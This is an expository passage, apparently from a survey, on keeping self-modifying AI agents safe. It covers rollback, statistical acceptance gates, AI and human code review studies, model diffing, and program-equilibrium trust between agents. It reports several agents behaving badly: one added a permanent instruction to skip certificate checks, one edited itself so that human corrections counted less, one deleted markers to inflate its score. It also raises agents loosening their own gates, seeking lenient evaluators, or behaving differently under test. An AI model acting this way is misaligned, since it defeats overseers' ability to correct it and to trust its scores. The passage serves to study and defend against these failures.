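Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version passes the current tests, since a program that passed the old tests may fail the current ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend validated rollback, which restores a saved program that passes the current tests and pauses the agent if no saved program does.

This need not undo all the progress. In their main study, with 288 groups of runs over 12 generations, validated rollback ended with fully correct programs that, on average, cost over 43% less to run than the founder. Running the full set of tests from the start did equally well. These figures leave out the cost of the tests, which can exceed the savings if a program is used only briefly.

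The starting point for repairs also matters. Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder produced the 42 failed programs that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair. When the three original models did the repairs themselves, 14 programs were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed code, compared with one when they edited the founder instead. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

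Rollback also has to restore a version from before the harmful change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. Some benchmark tasks used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for, so the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip the certificate checks that protect web connections. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. To make the system safe, someone would have to restore a version that predates the instruction, or find the instruction and remove it.

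Repair becomes harder if the agent also changes how it learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections but edits itself so that the corrections count for less and less. Its ordinary test scores can stay high while correcting it becomes nearly impossible. Detecting this requires giving the agent a few corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

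### Replacing the evaluator

Some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no fixed test for scoring the result. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. It divides the search into epochs and lets the objective change only between them. The coding agents it produced did better on two coding benchmarks than a baseline related to the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and the method also improved paper and proof writing.

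Freezing the evaluator for an epoch makes scores from that epoch comparable and prevents an agent from raising its score by getting a more lenient evaluator partway through. Between epochs, someone still has to decide whether the new evaluator is better than the old one. They can't rely on the agents' scores for this, because a more lenient evaluator also raises them.

One safeguard is to test the old and new evaluators on trusted examples, such as programs with known faults and proofs that experts have checked, and to switch only if the new one makes fewer mistakes. The agents must not be able to edit these examples, and the system has to rescore its archive after each switch, or outdated agents will stay in first place on their old scores. The gains reported for the Red Queen Gödel Machine are in ability, and are not evidence that a long series of evaluators would keep measuring what people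 want.

### Looking at the same data many times

Most self-improving agents accept any change that scores higher on a small validation set. *PACE* (2026) points out that this amounts to running many significance tests without correcting for their number. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% and it proposes 20 edits that make no difference. On 100 validation tasks, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 edits will score about 69% on average, an apparent gain of 9 points.

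Testing each edit on new tasks would solve the problem, but agents rarely have enough tasks with known answers. *PACE* proposes an anytime-valid test, which stays valid no matter how often one checks the results or when one stops testing.

A simple test of this kind works like a series of bets. It starts with 1 dollar and compares the old and new versions on one task after another, ignoring tasks on which they do equally well. The money is multiplied by 1.5 each time the new version does better and by 0.5 each time it does worse. If the new version is no better, every bet is at best fair, and the probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A gate that accepts the new version at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% risk of accepting one that is no better, even if someone checks after every task. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. A version that wins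 three out of four of the counted tasks will typically need between 20 and 30 of them.

The bets are fair only if the edit was not made to fit the tasks. An agent that has already seen the tasks can write an edit that scores better on them without being better in general. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the search for proposals from the tests that confirm them. If their risk budget set a test's risk at 1 in 1,000, the betting gate would accept the edit only at 1,000 dollars.

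The evidence for their method comes from numerical and synthetic experiments, though Gao, Qi and Cui's gate did well on real tasks. A statistical certificate covers only the score the gate measures, so it would not have stopped the agent that deleted the markers, because that agent's score really had gone up.

### When a validation gain stops being informative

The number of proposals an agent tests matters less if it could have proposed only a few different changes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study how an agent's range of possible successors limits what it can learn from data. They measure this range by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples on which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

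In one example, an agent predicts yes or no from the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any answers on ten different points, even answers chosen by tossing a coin, so a perfect score on those points is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh correctly. If the agent raises the degree whenever its fit improves, the polynomial can become flexible enough to match any answers on a fixed set of points, however large.

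Wang and colleagues consider the set of all predictors the agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that some amount of data is enough for reliable learning, whatever its source, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because an endless series of different fixed predictors can include a match for any pattern, even though each one has a VC dimension of 0.

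They propose a gate with two conditions:

- the new version belongs to a family, chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K;
- its error rate on the validation set is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here, τ is the true improvement required, and ε allows for chance errors in measuring each version. Up to a constant factor,

ε = √((K + ln(1/δ))/n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 examples, a risk of 5% and a constant factor of 1, the requirements are as follows.

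| VC dimension K | Chance error ε | Validation gain needed, in addition to τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.101 | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 0.317 | 63 points |
| 2,500 | 0.500 | 100 points |

At K = 2,500, the validation gain needed to guarantee a true improvement exceeds 100 points, which is more than an error rate can fall. Lowering the required gain back to 7 points would take about 1.9 million examples in the gate.

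The allowance ε covers every member of the family at once, so the gate can use the same validation set for any number of changes. This holds only if nobody chose the family or the thresholds after looking at that set. The number of accepted changes is limited because each one lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

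A similar bound for finite lists shows why this is hard to apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine. If someone had fixed a list of 81 agents in advance and tested them on 200 randomly chosen tasks, all the measured scores would be within about 14 points of the true ones, with 95% confidence. A gain of 30 points would be just enough to show some improvement. But the bound doesn't cover the machine's agents, because their parents wrote the edits after reading the test logs and could have written countless others. Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate a useful limit on capacity for agents that change several parts of themselves at once.

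An agent that exceeds the limit may still succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do well on new data even when worst-case bounds of this kind give no guarantee. The theorem also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source, so staying within the limit doesn't protect an agent if that source changes. The permission service that introduced delegated permissions would violate this assumption.

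The guarantee also depends on the gate staying unchanged. An agent that accepts any change that raises its own utility may have a reason to loosen the limit on K. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring a second gate to approve changes to it. The second gate would need protection too, and they do not claim to have solved this regress.

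## Can a human or an AI reviewer judge a change by reading it?

Reading a change can reveal faults that no test would trigger, but reviewers let many ordinary faults through. Most software companies use code review, in which a developer submits a change as a pull request showing the lines removed and added, and someone else reads it before it is merged into the main program. AI models now do much of both the writing and the reviewing.

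### What the changed lines show

If an agent proposes to delete the line "Stop unless x × y = 12" from the guarded child, anyone who reads the change can see that the child will no longer check the product, without finding a pair that exposes the missing check. A reader can also spot an edit to a protected file, or a branch that takes effect only after a certain date.

Now suppose the agent replaces x × y in that line with a call to a shared function, product(x, y). The new line is correct only as long as that function multiplies correctly, so the reviewer has to open another file to check the function and find out who may edit it. The program that saved the result of a permission check had a similar fault, which appeared only when the service introduced delegated permissions.

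The reviewer also has to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of a few short Python functions and had language models review them. The models caught every textbook bug. For bugs that broke a convention of the field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the convention and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known points. In all five reviews of it, the model questioned whether the input was sorted but declared the code correct. These experiments are tiny, but the failure makes sense because nothing in the function showed which method the field uses.

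### What reviewers catch

A review gate is most useful for catching wrong changes that pass the ordinary tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every result, Shen and colleagues counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

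Each model reviewed every patch once at each of three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers. It had the bug report, the patch and the whole repository, and it could run code, but it had no access to the web or the stricter tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
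| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | $0.044 / $0.095 / $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | $0.023 / $0.027 / $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

More effort helped, but the best setting, Opus at high effort, still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong by the stricter tests. Out of 1,000 such patches, Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong ones and 48 of the 833 correct ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 83% before review to 91% among those accepted.

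These figures may understate the reviewers' accuracy. The stricter tests derive from the official fix, and some check for behaviour that the bug report did not require. A language model compared the tests with the reports and judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of the 6. Six patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's judgements. The false alarms are also disputable, because 18 of the 27 identified a real defect that the official fix shares.

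Reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times across all settings, and in 111 of those cases their comments named the defect. A gate that uses only the verdict ignores these comments, but a person who reads them could act on them. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a reviewer of this kind check every change, though the results don't make such reviewers look good.

Human and AI reviewers tend to find different issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 739 comments in which human reviewers had asked for changes to 240 pull requests, then had ChatGPT-4, now an old model, review the same code. The model raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but it suggested about 2.4 times as many changes. About 40% of the comments that only the model made pointed to meaningful problems, which implies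 that it found several hundred problems the human reviewers had not mentioned.

Giving people an AI review to start from does not necessarily combine these strengths. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted faults. Those who started from a ChatGPT review reported more low-severity faults, but the number of more serious faults reported did not differ significantly. Factors unrelated to the code can also influence human reviewers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers were influenced by the author's seniority, but not by whether the author disclosed using AI.

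### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

Coding agents often review a patch in the same conversation in which they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. When the models rated patches in a new conversation, a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when a model rated its patch in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings were more generous in the same conversation, especially for failing patches. Telling a model that it had written a patch did not cause the effect by itself, so starting a new conversation for the review is a simple remedy.

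When a model reviews its own change in a new conversation, the reviewer still has the same weights as the writer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model also overlapped more in the errors they found (52%) than reviews by different models did (37% to 46%).

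However, two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair. The gain may therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song worked alone and could not verify the records of some same-model reviews, so the result needs repeating.

Two studies of tasks other than code review support the idea that models share blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had 12 models from four families check one another's solutions. Models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Across families, a model was more likely to accept a wrong solution when its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that behaved like them, even after controlling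 for those models' accuracy.

Some of this favouritism is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But on tasks they were bad at, models still preferred their own answers when those were worse. This is a problem for code review, since those are the tasks where a model is most likely to write a wrong patch.

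An AI reviewer that already knows the correct fix can still accept wrong patches. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the bug report alone. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it recalled completely, compared with 31% for bugs whose fix it recalled only partly. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but those bugs may also have been harder to review.

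Using different authors does not guarantee independent mistakes either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave programmers the same specification and had them work separately. Their programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read ambiguous passages in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. It found that a vote among several programs was more reliable on average than a single program, but a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

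### More changes than people can read

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is based on lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In January, a spokesperson put Claude's share at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also cited an estimate that AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

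An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Engineers still direct and review Claude's work, and Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck. The company does not report what share of changes people read or how often the automated reviewer raises false alarms. It also attributes the code in the retrospective test to its engineers, so the test does not show how many bugs Claude would catch in its own code.

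*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changes when output rises this fast. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

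| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its baseline, though He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of the gain linked to AI use is 1.46 times. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests by AI were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review, so reviewers were not more lenient with them.

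He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of review. The merge rate is the share of pull requests that get merged, so it stays high if reviewers approve changes without reading them. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault after the merge and decides to undo the change instead of fixing it.

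A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of faults. If developers undo 2% of 1,000 changes a month, and later 2% of 3,100, the rate stays the same but the number of undone changes rises from 20 to 62. He and colleagues looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found none, but they could not link a fix to the lines it repaired with their data. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For a self-modifying agent, the delay before a fault appears matters most, because a new version that will start making errors next year causes no reverts this year.

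Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with such traces. This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and AI closed without explicit review.

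### Comparing two versions of a model's weights

When an agent fine-tunes itself, billions of numerical weights may each change slightly, and a reviewer could not tell what the new version does by reading a list of the differences. Researchers can instead compare the two versions' activations as they process the same text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a network produces for every token (a word or part of a word) and that later layers use.

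One tool for this comparison is a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of both versions with one shared set of features. For each token, it calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the old version's activations, a, and the new version's, b:

a ≈ Σ fᵢuᵢ  and  b ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ.

Here, uᵢ is the pattern that feature i adds to the old version's activations, and vᵢ is the pattern it adds to the new version's. If uᵢ is close to zero and vᵢ is not, the feature exists only in the new version. Researchers read the passages where the feature is active to work out what it might represent. They test this interpretation by adding vᵢ to the new version's activations (called steering) and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected.

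*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applied this method to two pairs of models, one being Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half the text came from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. It used steering to check the features that seemed relevant to differences in behaviour.

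Those models came from separate training runs and differ a great deal. A self-modification may be only a short round of fine-tuning, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which proposes a crosscoder for such cases, argues that existing ones are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes. One reason is that crosscoders are trained to keep their average error low, so a rare change has little effect on what they learn. A change that affects one token in 100,000 would appear in only 1,000 of the 100 million pairs.

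If the text never includes the trigger for a new behaviour, such as a certain date, the comparison may miss that behaviour. A crosscoder trained on one layer can also miss changes in other layers, and it never reconstructs its own layer perfectly, so some differences remain in the part it fails to reconstruct. A feature that passes the steering check is therefore good evidence of a change, but finding no such feature is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain planted changes.

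### Who checks the reviewer

The main argument for AI reviewers is that they can inspect far more than people can. A review by Haiku 5.5 costs less than a cent, so a company can afford one for every change. AI reviewers also read material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers, and several remarked that the AI had examined the code behind a paper. In one case, the AI found a possible error in a paper's core data by reading raw code that, according to one scientist, a human reviewer would not have opened.

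AI can also make human inspection faster. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studied warnings from automatic bug-finding programs. When a language model explained a warning, people took about 3 minutes on average to check it, down from about 10.

The objection is that someone still has to check the AI reviewer, and people may delegate that too. At least one of the scientists checked an AI reviewer's claims by asking another AI system, Claude Code. Adding more AI reviewers does not solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some told to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. False reports like this take up people's time. The software project curl stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated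 submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

A rejection is easier to check than an acceptance. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 216 of the 232 rejections came with a concrete input and its output, or with a command and its result. Anyone can rerun these without trusting the reviewer. Someone still has to decide what the right output is. An AI-written check may not settle that, because *VerifierBench* (2026) found that such checks accept valid solutions less reliably than they reject invalid ones.

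When a reviewer accepts a change, it provides nothing comparable to run, yet unsafe changes get through when they are accepted. An operator can estimate how often the reviewer wrongly accepts a change by mixing known faults into the changes it reviews, much as Song did. This estimate covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and an agent that rewrites itself may introduce others.

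## How can one agent trust another whose code it can read?

An agent may have to decide whether to rely on a program that someone else owns, for instance before trading with it. If both can read each other's code, each can base its decision on what the other will do. This is circular, because what the other will do may depend on that decision. Either agent may also have rewritten itself since they last met.

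The usual model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a dollar more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get $1 each.

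In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. He defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

### Programs that trust only exact copies

One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and trace the idea to work from the 1980s. Suppose one owner submits CliqueBot. If the other submits the same text, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2 dollars. If the other submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and the other owner gets at most 1 dollar. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium, and they cooperate even though they play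 only once.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. A CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python also defect against each other.

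An agent that modifies itself cannot depend on trust that requires identical source code. If it corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, it and every partner still running the old text will defect against each other, because their texts no longer match. The owners could give each program a list of approved texts, but they would have to update every list after every change. Barasz and colleagues object that people would then do all the reasoning about which programs deserve trust.

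Comparing two programs' behaviour instead of their text would solve the problem, but by Rice's theorem no program can do this correctly for every pair. However, a program only needs to know that the other will cooperate with it, and it can look for a proof of that.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues build a program called FairBot on this idea. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

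Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome got it wrong at first.

Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □A means there is a proof of A. Peano arithmetic proves each line below.

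| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | The code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, from line 4 |

Since Peano arithmetic proves line 5, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Only line 1 depends on the programs, and it requires only that each one cooperates if it finds such a proof. The two programs can therefore be written by different people in different languages.

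Line 4 has the same form as the statement that the parent in the register task could not prove. But line 4 follows from the FairBots' code, because they act on a proof that they cooperate, whereas a proof has no influence on whether 4 × 4 is 12. Löb's theorem then lets us prove from line 4 that they cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, provided that both can prove everything in some shared theory that is strong enough for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is inconsistent, yet they still cooperate. However, other programs can exploit the FairBot with the false axiom. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction, and that program would defect.

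### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 dollars when it could safely have taken 3. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to avoid this, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot;
- the other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows what each program's owner earns against various opponents.

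| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Exact copy | Rewritten copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent for this step. Without that axiom, it could not cooperate even with itself.

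The test on a third program is essential. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that decide only by what they can prove about their opponents' actions. They show that to reach mutual cooperation with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, such a program must consider how its opponent treats third parties.

### Limited proof length

FairBot as described cannot be run, because no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch gives a runnable version that searches all proofs of up to k characters, cooperates if one shows that the other program cooperates, and otherwise defects. If k is very small, two such programs find no such proof and defect, but Critch proves that they cooperate once k is large enough.

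The proof uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If the theory proves

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k), for every k,

then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Here, f(k) is the proof length available, and it has to grow fast enough as k increases. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that growing faster than the logarithm of k is sufficient if a program can expand and check a proof in time proportional to its length. The logarithm comes in because the proof has to mention k, and a number takes far fewer symbols to write than its size. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits. The proof system must therefore write numbers compactly, and Critch also lets it use abbreviations.

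Critch's result covers more than FairBots. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most k + G(n) characters shows that its opponent will cooperate, where n is the length of the opponent's code. G(n) allows longer proofs about longer programs. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate when their values of k are large enough.

An agent could therefore rewrite most of its code and keep its partners' trust, as long as the new version is still G-fair. But how large a partner's limit on proof length must be depends on both programs. A rewrite that makes the code harder to reason about could make the shortest proof longer than a partner's limit, and the partner would then defect.

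Searching for proofs is also extremely slow if the program tries every text in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the search order does not affect the theorem. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works only if the programs are similar enough for a prepared proof to fit. Critch and colleagues leave open how to build two FairBots that cooperate on an ordinary computer using an existing theorem prover, and how much the two may differ.

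### A friendlier rule that leads to defection

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs with a large enough proof limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more cooperative than FairBot and, if its proofs are sound, never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

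Two CUPODs defect against each other for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that both CUPODs defect, each finds it and defects, which makes the statement true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

If proofs are limited to 10 characters, two CUPODs find none and therefore cooperate. An owner who raises the limit can turn this mutual cooperation into mutual defection, even though the change looks like a harmless improvement. With two FairBots, raising the limit can instead turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation.

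A reviewer who read such a change would probably misjudge it. Critch and colleagues gave about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty around five minutes to discuss the FairBot question. About 95% wrongly expected FairBot to defect against itself. Even specialists don't know some outcomes. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot takes advantage of CUPOD but have not proved it, although each program is only a few lines long.

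They also apply the result to human institutions that let each other inspect their procedures. An institution that cooperates only because it cannot see enough to predict a betrayal may stop cooperating once it can. They suggest that institutions adopt a rule like FairBot's before becoming transparent.

### Programs that nobody can analyse

FairBot defects against any program it cannot prove cooperative, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives owners a reason to write code that others can check. But if an agent's decisions come from a neural network, it may be impossible to prove that the agent will cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. An owner could put the final decision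 in a few lines of ordinary code, as in the guarded child, but only if such a rule can capture when the agent should cooperate.

An agent can also run the other agent's program to see what it does. Two programs that each run the other before deciding would never finish, because every run would start another. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would act against FairBot, and copies that action.

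When two of these programs meet, the chain of runs ends as soon as one of them cooperates without running its opponent. Every program in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 runs on average. An owner who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 dollars 5% of the time and 1 dollar otherwise, an average of $1.10, which is less than mutual cooperation would earn. But the ε-grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot one time in 20, while a FairBot with true axioms never does.

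This method works even on programs that nobody can interpret, and it gives the same result for any two programs that behave identically. But the agent needs the other program's complete code and weights, and enough computing power to run them. The program must also act the same way in the simulation as it will in the game. A program in the mathematical model can't tell the two apart, but a real one could check the clock, like the child that writes 4 and 4 after a certain date, or look for signs of a test environment.

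Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 95%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the expected number of simulations grows without limit. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work either. Suppose player 1 can punish either of the other two. If it simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

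Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each program passes a shortened version of the sequence to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels, and the process ends with probability 1. With these programs, the players can reach any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each player more than the others could hold them to. Without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation cannot reach all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's text-matching programs can.

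### Whether different designs trust each other

An agent that replaces its proof search with simulation would want its old partners to keep cooperating with it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that they often will. Oesterheld considers FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Under one condition, any two of these four cooperate. CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other.

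The proof that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other takes only a few lines. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The ε-grounded program either cooperates without looking or copies FairBot's move, so in that case it cooperates too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded program cannot strictly meet this requirement, because it cooperates with every opponent with probability at least ε. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. For the two programs to cooperate with each other, θ can be at most 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, a threshold of 95% leads to mutual cooperation. With a threshold of 99%, PrudentBot defects, and the ε-grounded program cooperates only 5% of the time.

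These results are for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. They also cover only four designs, all of which researchers invented for this purpose.

### Language models that read the code

Programs written by ordinary tournament entrants have rarely made good use of their opponents' code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models may do better, because they can read unfamiliar programs without a formal proof.

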